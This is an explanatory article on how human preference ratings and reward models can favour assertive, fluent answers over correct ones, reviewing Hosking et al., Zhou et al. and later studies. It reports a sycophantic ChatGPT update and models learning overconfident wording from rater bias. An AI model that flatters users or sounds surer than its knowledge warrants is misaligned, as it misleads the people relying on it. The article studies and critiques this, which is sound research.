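# Human raters who prefer assertive, fluent answers to factually correct ones

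## What a human preference score is and how it can miss the truth

A human preference score is a number that summarises how much people like a language model's answers. A language model is the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People known as raters read the answers and rate them one at a time or in pairs. Developers turn the ratings into scores, which they use to rank models and to train new ones. Some raters are crowd workers, whom companies recruit online and who need no expertise in the subject. Others are specialists, or users who click a thumbs-up under an answer.

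Raters often miss factual errors, meaning statements that are false regardless of what the user's question assumed. They also tend to score confident, fluent answers higher, and a model trained on their scores may learn the same preference. A stronger claim is that preference scores measure persuasive presentation rather than helpfulness or honesty. Whether that is true depends partly on how the scores are produced, because factual accuracy can stop affecting the score at several points between a rater's first reading and the final number.

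### Ratings, choices and votes

In the simplest format, a rater sees one answer and scores it from 1 to 5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a sample scale: 5 for an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 for an acceptable one, and 1 for one that is incorrect or unhelpful. The scale mixes correctness with clarity. A clear, useful answer with one false sentence fits none of the descriptions well, and the rater has to decide how much to lower the score for the error.

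More often, raters compare two answers to the same question and mark their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. In its early work, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-step scale with no midpoint, which forced raters to choose. Developers usually record only which answer won and discard how strongly the rater preferred it. As Lambert points out, the winning answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

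The best-known public version is Chatbot Arena, a voting site that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. They had visitors compare answers rather than grade them because so many strangers were unlikely to share one grading standard. They also found that the votes agreed well with expert raters' votes. But the site has no answer key, so nothing in the procedure compensates when a visitor doesn't know the correct answer and doesn't look it up.

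### From choices to numbers

A pile of votes is not yet a score. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each competitor a score and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference between two scores. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the logistic function of *a* − *b*. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so raters should choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88. In practice, analysts start with the votes and look for the set of scores that makes those votes most probable.

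Leaderboards often rescale preference scores to resemble chess ratings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an analysis of Arena votes, uses the convention that a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. On that scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins only about 64 of every 100 votes between them.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same votes as scores of 7 and 6, so no point on the scale corresponds to "true" or even "good enough". If every model on a site answered every question falsely, the votes would still produce a ranking. The "both are bad" button could register such a failure, but the 2026 analysis excludes those votes and counts a tie as half a win for each side. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two further conditions for a sound ranking, which are an unbiased sample of comparisons and a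 chain of comparisons that links every model to every other. Both conditions concern which models are compared, so a leaderboard could meet them and still rest on votes from people who believed false answers.

### Scores as a training signal

Ranking is one use of preference data. The other is training, where raters' mistakes have longer consequences.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which yields a base model. They then train it further as an assistant, which yields a post-trained model. Lambert shows the contrast with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two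 terms, then stops. Both outputs name the right president. Post-training changed the manner of the answer here, which is a large part of what raters see.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought raters into post-training. In its classic form, developers start with a model that can already answer questions and collect raters' choices between pairs of its answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers need the reward model because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. Some developers skip it and train the model directly on the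 pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation.

The reward model learns through the Bradley–Terry formula. For each pair, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If it scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, they are 0.27 and 1.31. Training reduces the loss over many thousands of pairs. The loss depends only on the rater's choice and the two scores, so when a rater preferred a false answer, the reward model lowers its loss by scoring that answer higher.

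Developers can also use reward models instead of human judges to compare systems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) discusses this use together with training, since the same learned preferences can distort both.

### How much developers still rely on human preferences

RLHF was the centre of post-training in 2022 but no longer is. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change from a single pipeline of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning to the recipes of 2025 and 2026. These rely heavily on large-scale training on automatically checked tasks, and several developers also merge separately trained specialist models into one. A program decides whether the answer to a sum matches or a piece of code passes its tests, so no human rater can be swayed by how the answer is written. But *What Broke & Why*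 (2026), a guide to post-training, notes that a program cannot check most open-ended helpfulness.

Other substitutes apply more widely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies to an answer one by one. Developers also use models instead of people to choose between answers. In the February 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Even so, Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", and that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF despite their training on checkable problems.

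The companies' documents support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of its crowd workers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model includes preference data from reinforcement learning, and notes that chats that users rate with a thumbs up or down may be used in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists human-preference data as part of post-training. The companies have not made public how much weight these data carry relative to automatic checks and judgements by other models. Human preference seems to have become one signal among several, and it probably matters most for open-ended answers, where a program cannot catch the mistakes that raters let through.

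### Helpful, honest and liked

Developers collect preferences hoping to make models helpful and honest, but a preference records only that somebody liked an answer. One small example is enough to show that being liked, being helpful and being honest are different properties.

Suppose a pupil asks which planet is the hottest, and a model answers, "Mercury. It orbits closest to the Sun, so it receives the most heat, and its days reach about 430 °C." The temperature is correct and the reasoning sounds right, but the hottest planet is Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat. The pupil may well like the answer, particularly if they had already guessed Mercury, even though it won't help with their homework.

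Honesty is separate from truth. An answer is honest when it matches the information the model has, including its doubts. If the model's training left it with the wrong planet, the Mercury answer is an honest mistake. If the model reliably answers Venus when the question is worded differently, the Mercury answer misrepresents what the model has learned. A model with no usable information could honestly say that it does not know, but that would not help the pupil either. Rewarding honesty is therefore harder than rewarding truth, because a rater cannot tell from the answer what information the model had.

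In one real product, the answers users liked were not always the most helpful. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on a flawed model update of 25 April 2025, which had added a reward signal from users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. Sycophancy differs from sounding sure, but a score that records approval can reward both.

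### Missed, discounted and outweighed errors

The Mercury answer can score well in three ways. The error is *missed* if the rater does not know the correct planet is Venus and does not check. It is *discounted* if the rater knows but regards one wrong planet as a small slip in an otherwise useful reply, and deducts little or nothing. It is *outweighed* if the rater deducts a good deal for it but still rates the answer above its rival because it is so much clearer and better organised.

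Presentation can outweigh factual accuracy in a rater's choice. It covers everything about an answer that can change while its factual claims stay the same, including tone, layout and fluency (how grammatical, well organised and easy to read it is). In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, one answer states in a sentence that exercise brings better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood, and another gives the same benefits as a numbered list. A rater who prefers the list is expressing a preference about layout, since both answers make the same claims about exercise.

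The three cases can produce the same score. In a hypothetical example, a plain, correct answer averages 3.0 out of 5, while the Mercury answer gains points for its polish and loses points for its error.

| What happens to the error | Gain for presentation | Raters who notice | Deduction by those who notice | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | +1.0 | 10% | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Discounted | +1.0 | 100% | 0.2 | 3.8 |
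| Outweighed | +1.8 | 100% | 1.0 | 3.8 |

In every row, the false answer scores 0.8 higher than the plain, correct one. The average penalty for an error is the share of raters who notice it multiplied by the points those raters deduct, so a low penalty can mean either that few raters noticed or that those who did deducted little. The gain for presentation is also unknown. One observed score can't determine all three values, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would only make the 3.8 more precise. A choice between two answers gives even less information, because it records which one the rater preferred but not by how much.

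Different raters of the same answer can fall into different cases in the table, and one case can lead to another, because a confident tone may be why a rater fails to check. Raters also don't usually apply fixed penalties for errors. *RLBFF* (2025), from researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, notes that human judgements usually lack explicit criteria, so two raters who both give a 4 may have weighed the answer's strengths and faults differently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo object to single overall scores because they hide such trade-offs. In their experiments, raters under-detected factual errors and gave them little weight.

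An ordinary preference score does not include the measurements needed to separate these cases. Researchers have to establish independently which answers contain errors, then ask raters to mark the errors they see. This gives a detection rate, which is the share of faulty answers in which the rater notices a fault. Comparing scores from raters who noticed an error with scores from raters who did not gives a rough idea of how much weight raters give to the errors they notice. To measure the effect of presentation, researchers have to rewrite answers without changing their claims, or correct for style statistically, as Arena's operators have tried to do.

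Giving raters more time or a search engine may help those who missed an error, but it will do little about those who noticed the error and let it go. In that case, the developer would have to change the instructions or remove the accuracy judgement from the overall score.

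## Factual errors that raters miss, and the effect of assertive wording

Assertiveness is how sure an answer sounds, whether or not it is right. "Mercury is certainly the hottest planet" is more assertive than "Mercury might be the hottest planet", though both name the wrong planet. If raters miss errors more often when the wording is assertive, a developer can raise a model's scores just by making its tone more assertive. Hosking and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in 2023. Their results support it, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears from the published percentages.

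### Assertiveness, confidence and persuasion

An answer's assertiveness can differ from the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that answer. Researchers can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives each answer. A model that answers "Mercury" in 55 of 100 runs is close to undecided, but it may write "certainly" all 55 times. Assertiveness also differs from accuracy, since a true sentence can sound hesitant, and from persuasiveness, which is an answer's effect on the reader's beliefs. A tentative answer may persuade if it gives good reasons, and a flat assertion may put off a sceptical reader.

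To measure assertiveness, researchers have people or language models judge the wording. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a language model scores each statement from 0 (hesitant or non-committal) to 1 (no room for doubt), and its instructions rank "almost certain" above "very good chance". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) classes wording as hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") or assertive ("definitely"). Two raters coded the wording separately from correctness, so an answer could count as both assertive and wrong. At first they agreed poorly about the wording, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 1.0 after re-reading the definitions and scoring again. Some of the disagreement may have come from plain statements such as "Mercury is the hottest planet", which contains no word of certainty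 but still sounds sure. The coding rules class such statements as qualified by default.

The cleanest comparisons keep the claim the same and change only the wording. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), participants read two texts that made the same scientific claim and marked which one made it more confidently. Hosking and colleagues measured assertiveness more loosely, by asking raters how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was under the single label "Persuasiveness". Their ratings therefore mix how sure an answer sounds with how convincing the rater found it, so a well-argued answer could score high even if its tone was restrained.

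### Which errors lower the overall score

The first experiment examined how much each kind of error costs an answer. Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts from four models and a set of human-written references. The tasks were to summarise a news article, write a product description from a specification, or answer a how-to question. Crowd raters from the recruitment site Prolific judged the texts in pairs, with four raters for each text. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered yes or no to ten questions about errors:

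- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims to be a person or to be able to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers instructed raters on the error form to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 a pair for this work, twice the rate for overall scores.

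Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the overall scores from the error marks:

overall score ≈ *b* − *w*₁*x*₁ − *w*₂*x*₂ − … − *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

Each *x* is 1 if the raters marked that type of error and 0 if they did not, and each *w* is the number of points the error takes off the score. Lasso regression, which shrinks weak weights to zero, left six types with some weight. Refusal lowered the score by far the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. The four types with zero weight each occurred in under 1% of texts, so the experiment could hardly have measured their effect. Rarity does not explain the low weight of factual errors, because raters marked them in 6% of texts, averaged over the five sources, and marked refusals in about 2%.

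The low weight may mean that the people who gave the overall scores missed the errors or that they discounted them. The regression cannot separate the two, because a different group marked the errors.

The error marks may also have been wrong, which would shrink the weight further. Suppose a real factual error lowers an answer's score by a full point. If half of the flagged texts and 15% of the unflagged ones contain such an error, the two groups will differ by only 0.35 points on average. Refusals don't have this problem, because almost anyone can recognise one. Agreement between raters suggests that mislabelling matters here. Hosking and colleagues had five more raters judge a random 200 pairs and measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of all the error types. Even 0.64 may overstate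 the raters' accuracy, since five people who all overlook the same error agree perfectly.

A test with mismatched answers gives a more direct reason to doubt raters' factual marks. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one answer in a pair with the same model's answer to a different request, so a question about banana bread might get instructions for mending a bicycle tyre. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the mismatch doesn't make an answer less true and the form had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and then find errors to match it, in which case a mark for factual error partly reflects the rater's dislike of the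 answer.

Some raters checked answers against a list of errors before giving an overall score. Their scores correlated more strongly with nearly every error type than those of raters who never saw the list. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, since the list drew attention to faults that raters might otherwise have ignored. Part of the increase would appear even without priming, because raters can deduct points only for errors they notice. Checking for errors had little effect on the average score, which was 3.59 among raters who checked and 3.65 among the others. Adding an error checklist to a rating form may therefore change which answers score well without making raters much stricter overall.

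### The same tasks in different tones

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers by adding an instruction, hidden from raters, before each request. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Two more varied the complexity of the language, one by asking for short words, as if for a child, and the other by asking for long words and technical terms. A baseline set had no style instruction. Five models, including Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat in place of the human references, wrote 1,500 answers in total. Separate groups of crowd raters gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated each answer's assertiveness and complexity. The assertiveness and complexity ratings shifted as intended, although raters also tended to find simple answers less assertive.

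Telling a model to sound sure could also change how many mistakes it makes, so the three authors checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers in which each group marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd raters | Authors | 95% interval for authors' figure | Crowd figure ÷ authors' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
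| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 12–32% | 0.21 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 15–37% | 0.09 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 6–25% | 0.57 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 11–30% | 0.24 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 16–37% | 0.20 |

Crowd raters marked far fewer factual errors than the authors in every condition. In assertive answers, the crowd marked about one error for every eleven that the authors marked, compared with more than one for every two in cautious answers. The crowd found the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones. The authors found the fewest in cautious answers, and more in assertive answers than in the baseline, so the crowd ranked the tones in the wrong order if the authors' counts were right.

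The last column compares the number of errors the crowd marked with the number the authors found. It does not show that raters caught 9% of the errors in assertive answers, because a detection rate requires matching each crowd mark to a real error in the same answer. If the authors find 12 errors in 100 cautious answers and the crowd marks 7, the crowd may have caught 7 of the 12, or it may have caught 2 and wrongly flagged 5 sound answers. The ratio is 0.58 in both cases, but the detection rate is 58% in the first and 17% in the second. Such false alarms can be common. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 error marks that human annotators had made in other texts and judged only 45.3% of them correct.

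The way the researchers combined the marks has the opposite effect, lowering the ratio. They took the majority view of the four raters and scored a tie as half an error, so they did not count an error that only one rater noticed. If each rater had an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, this rule would record about 22% of the errors, close to the baseline ratio of 0.21. An individual rater may therefore notice more errors than the ratios suggest.

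### How firm the result is

The published error rates are based on few answers. The 300 checked answers covered five conditions, with 60 answers in each before excluding refusals. The percentages fit 12 errors in 59 baseline answers, 14 in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The intervals in the table, calculated from those counts with the Wilson method, overlap heavily, so it isn't even clear that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones.

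The gap between the crowd and the authors was about 22 percentage points for assertive answers and 5 for cautious ones. A rough calculation that treats the samples as independent gives a difference of 17 points between these gaps, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 32. Raters therefore seem to have missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, though perhaps only slightly more. Compared with the models' ordinary answers, assertive wording widened the gap by about 6 points, but the interval runs from roughly −9 to 22, so the experiment cannot establish that an assertive instruction made raters miss more errors.

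The crowd's figures are based on more answers. The crowd marked errors in 7.1% of cautious answers and 2.2% of assertive ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It would reflect accuracy only if the cautious answers contained about three times as many errors as the assertive ones, but the authors found about half as many. Raters may have trusted the assertive answers and missed their errors, or they may have disliked the cautious answers and marked errors that were not there, as they did with the mismatched answers. Either would favour assertive models in the scores, but only the first is a failure to notice errors.

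Refusals also complicate the comparison. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so leaving out refusals removed a much larger share of the cautious answers than of the others. The questions the cautious model still answered may have been easier. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that cautious answers were shorter and contained fewer factual claims that could be wrong. They report that including the refusals does not change their conclusions much.

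The instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model gave a recipe with cinnamon and cloves in the baseline condition. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a different recipe that involved boiling the berries with sugar and water. Under the cautious instruction, its answer included a disclaimer about knowing little about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater who judged these answers differently could have been responding to the content. Keeping the recipe the same and changing only the words that express certainty or doubt would have isolated the effect of assertiveness.

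Using the authors' own marks as the standard is a further weakness. They knew the hypothesis, and although raters could not see the instructions, they could notice an answer's tone. The authors concede in the paper that their marks were not strictly unbiased. In *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, Hosking (2024) writes that the authors had a "vested interest" and so took the time to check each output carefully. Motivated checkers probably find more real errors than hurried crowd workers, but they may also look harder where they expect errors.

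Careful checkers miss errors as well. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and people confirmed inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries. The authors' figure of 20.3% for baseline answers in the table could be too low for the same reason, in which case the crowd missed even more errors than the table implies.

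Inconsistencies with the request followed a similar pattern. The crowd marked them in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the authors marked them in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. The difference between tones is too small to be certain in a sample of this size. Still, the crowd missed many errors that a rater can find by comparing the answer with the text above it on the screen. Noticing a changed figure in the summary of an article takes no knowledge of the subject, so a rater who overlooks one probably did not compare the two closely. A confident tone may have given them less reason to.

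Complex language had no comparable effect on factual marks. The ratios for simple and complex answers, 0.20 and 0.24, are both close to the baseline. The authors found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones, but the intervals overlap here too. Hosking concludes in the 2024 article that assertiveness biases raters but complexity does not seem to. With so few checked answers, the study could have missed a moderate effect of complexity. Both styles did affect judgements of repetition. The authors found it in 10.5% of assertive answers and 15.2% of complex ones, while the crowd found it in 1.2% and 3.2%.

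### Do assertive answers score higher?

Ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68 and complexity at 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores of any condition, while the assertive and complex instructions raised perceived quality slightly. Raters also preferred longer answers until they became repetitive.

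Hosking and colleagues do not claim to know whether an assertive tone raises quality ratings or the reverse. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or they may judge an answer more assertive because they already think it is good. Having to rate how "assertive and persuasive" an answer is encourages the second. A common cause may also affect both ratings, since an evasive answer is both unhelpful and unassertive. The hidden instructions are somewhat better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers chose them before anyone rated the answers. But a model instructed to act "very knowledgeable" may also write a fuller answer.

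Hosking and colleagues also compared Command 52B with Llama 2 13B Chat to see whether training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2's answers were more assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, and the researchers offer the difference as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality.

The comparison between Llama 2 and Command is weak evidence. The models came from different companies and differed in size, training data and starting point. Hosking's article describes Command as not trained with RLHF, but according to the paper Cohere had fine-tuned it on preference scores, so both models had been trained on human preferences in some form. Llama 2 may also have been no more assertive than Command but given worse answers. Crowd raters marked irrelevant material in 19.8% of Llama 2's answers across all the conditions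 and in 3.2% of Command 52B's. That would lower Llama 2's quality scores and make it look too assertive for its quality. Two of the three authors also worked at Cohere, whose model appeared less assertive for its quality. The paper recommends repeating the comparison with two models that share a starting point.

### Tests since 2023

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the design with current ones. There is also little research on related questions. A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found just three studies that varied how certain an AI system appeared, with an average of 151 participants. More recent work has tested parts of the claim.

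Human raters still struggle to judge factual accuracy in long answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared human annotators with AI agents that had checking tools, using pairs of long factual answers where the researchers knew which was better. The agents picked the better answer more often. The researchers suggest time limits and fatigue as reasons, and cite the result on assertive wording as another sign that people pay too little attention to factual errors.

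Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, found the link between assertiveness and preference in a much larger set of votes, taken from 10,000 English conversations on the public voting site Chatbot Arena between June and August 2024. A language model marked which answer in each pair showed more of each of several traits, such as making confident statements or being factually correct. They then calculated how far voters' choices agreed with each trait beyond chance, and reduced the figure for traits on which many pairs did not differ. On the resulting scale from −1 to 1, confident statements scored 0.10 and factual correctness 0.11. Answers that admitted more uncertainty or limitations tended to lose, with a score of −0.05. The pattern for confidence and correctness was similar in PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations on controversial subjects.

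These figures don't show that voters care equally about tone and correctness. A pair in which both answers are correct adds nothing to the correctness score, however much the voter values correctness. The language model that judged correctness could also have made mistakes or been swayed by tone. Still, the figures show that the association between sounding sure and winning votes extends beyond the models and raters of the 2023 experiments.

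Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found little effect of tone, but their study's design could hardly have revealed one. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot replies about medical problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Five replies gave wrong advice, and between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the reply, agreed that the advice was accurate. The researchers had labelled eight replies confident and seven tentative, but when participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a seven-point scale, the confident replies averaged 4.9 and the tentative ones 5.0. In one reply labelled tentative, the chatbot told a person with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain", which many readers would take as reassurance.

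The same ratings may help explain the correlation of 0.68. The ten accurate replies averaged 5.4 for sounding confident and the five inaccurate ones averaged 4.0, although three of those five were in the confident group. Participants apparently heard more confidence in advice they believed. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just 15 replies and each differed in content. But it supports the possibility that some of Hosking and colleagues' raters called answers assertive because they already thought well of them.

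The largest recent experiment varied stated confidence directly. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was wrong in half of the conditions, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or a calculation that multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

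Among people who saw a confidence signal, right answers received an average rating of 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. High-confidence answers also averaged 3.77, and low-confidence answers 3.62. Confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. Signaling confidence raised ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, with no sign that it made errors in particular harder to notice. This fits a simple account in which people believe a confident source slightly more, whatever it tells them. However, this is a limited test of assertive wording, because three of the four kinds of signal were labels or percentages beside an unchanged answer. The fourth changed the text, with phrases such as "Plant experts agree", but it also added icons for sources.

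Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct, which the 2023 experiments had not done, and asked for their impression of the chatbot again. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, impressions fell by 1.85 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.43 if it was right. Across the whole sample, the gap in impressions between right and wrong answers grew from about 0.1 standard deviations to 2.4, and the type of signal no longer made a detectable difference. Most participants had missed the errors rather than noticed and discounted them, and they cared a great deal once they were told. But they were judging short answers in which the mistake spoiled the whole reply, and the question reminded them of it just before they answered. A rater who learns of one false date in a long and otherwise useful summary might well forgive it.

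## What raters do with answers that express doubt

Hosking and colleagues' raters gave their lowest quality scores to answers written in a cautious tone. Raters may reward certainty, punish doubt, or do both, and comparing assertive answers with cautious ones cannot separate these. Doing so takes a neutral version of the same answer:

- "I'm certain it's Venus."
- "It's Venus."
- "I think it's Venus."

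Phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm certain", are called strengtheners, and phrases that express doubt, such as "I think", are called hedges or, in some papers, weakeners. A rater gives a bonus for certainty by scoring "I'm certain it's Venus" above "It's Venus", and a penalty for doubt by scoring "I think it's Venus" below "It's Venus".

Raters who reward certainty teach a model to add words such as "certainly", which a wary reader can notice and discount. But if raters penalize doubt, the model learns to leave out "I think", and the reader can't tell that a doubt is missing.

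### Which wording people rely on

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested all three wordings in a trivia game about obscure capital cities. An imaginary AI agent called Marvin began each reply with a phrase such as "I think it's…", and players chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They never saw the city Marvin named, so they had little to go on except the wording. Twenty-five people each judged 106 items.

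Players relied on strengthened replies 89.4% of the time, plain ones 86.3% and hedged ones 9.5%. Adding certainty to a plain statement therefore raised reliance by about 3 percentage points, while adding doubt lowered it by about 77. Reliance had little room to rise because players already trusted most plain statements. People apparently hear a plain statement such as "It's Nouakchott" as a confident claim.

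The size of the penalty depends on the hedge. Many hedges in the game combined two expressions of doubt, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which 4% of players relied on. By comparison, 44% relied on "I think it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 64% on "I believe it's". With 25 players, each person accounts for 4 points, so the order of such close phrases means little. But the penalty for a mild "I think" was closer to 40 points than to 77.

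None of this shows that players disliked hedged answers, because looking something up is a sensible response to "I'm not sure", and a player who did so may have been grateful for the warning.

Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. Relying on Marvin earned a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, while looking the answer up scored nothing. For one group, Marvin's wording always matched the answer's accuracy. These players soon relied on 99% of strengthened answers and about 1% of hedged ones, so people can learn to use informative hedges very well.

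In the overconfident group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. Players relied on 81% of the strengthened answers in those rounds, though only 66% were right. Zhou and colleagues count this as overreliance, but the scoring rule makes that doubtful. About two of every three strengthened answers were right, so a player who trusted all three would finish a point ahead of one who looked them all up. Unless players could tell which answers were wrong, they would have maximised their score by relying on every strengthened answer.

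The later rounds are better evidence of harm. Marvin's wording matched his accuracy again for the last 30 rounds, yet the overconfident group averaged only 86%. Another group had started with five correct answers that Marvin hedged needlessly. They did worse than the overconfident group at first, averaging 66% against 76%, but then recovered to 98%, so the harm from misplaced certainty lasted longer. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so ordinary users might learn more slowly than these groups did.

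### Hedges in raters' choices

Zhou and colleagues examined rater preferences in four collections of paired answers, each pair with one chosen text and one rejected text. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used these collections to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, which is consistent with raters penalizing doubt. Strengtheners were also less common in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%), so the data don't show that raters rewarded certainty.

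These differences are statistically significant but very small. Because there are equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, the percentages imply that texts with a hedge won about 47% of the time and texts with a strengthener about 48%, compared with the 50% expected if raters were indifferent to both.

Comparing the wordings pair by pair gives somewhat larger effects. Plain texts won 9% more often than strengthened texts, and hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not in favour of certainty. The figures fit that conclusion, but strengthened texts did about as badly against plain texts as hedged texts did, so raters may simply prefer answers that don't comment on how sure the writer is.

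The clearest sign that raters prefer certainty to doubt is the 8% gap between hedged and strengthened texts, but it probably comes from few comparisons. If hedges and strengtheners occur independently at the rates above, only about 3 pairs in 1,000 compare one with the other. The gap is also hard to reconcile with the other two. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two wordings that lose to plain text by the same margin should tie with each other. Real answers needn't fit the formula, since each comparison uses different questions and texts, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

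The texts also differ in content, as they did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. A hedged answer may lose because it is vague, or because the model that wrote it had low confidence and got the facts wrong.

It is also unclear whether people made all the choices. Three of the collections are OpenAI's comparisons of web-assisted answers, its feedback on summaries, and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. The fourth is titled "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that software produced at least part of it. Zhou and colleagues describe all four as human-annotated and give one combined figure. If a program decided which texts in the synthetic set counted as "chosen", that part of the evidence reflects the program's rule rather than human preference. Separate figures for each collection would show how much this affects the result.

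### A larger penalty in the reward model

Zhou and colleagues next had OpenAssistant's reward model score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. This section includes those scores alongside the results for people.

| Wording | Players relied on it | Reward-model score | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | 89.4% | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
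| Plain | 86.3% | 4.03 | – | – |
| Hedged | 9.5% | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The reward model scored plain replies far above the others and hedged replies lowest. If its scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the 3.2-point gap between plain and strengthened replies implies that raters would choose the plain one 96 times in 100. The 2.7-point gap between strengthened and hedged replies implies that they would choose the strengthened one about 94 times in 100. Raters' actual choices were far less one-sided.

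Training may have exaggerated a slight human preference, but the test itself could also explain the difference. The reward model had learned from whole texts, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" is a fragment that doesn't name a city. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much one hedge would lower the score of a full and otherwise good answer.

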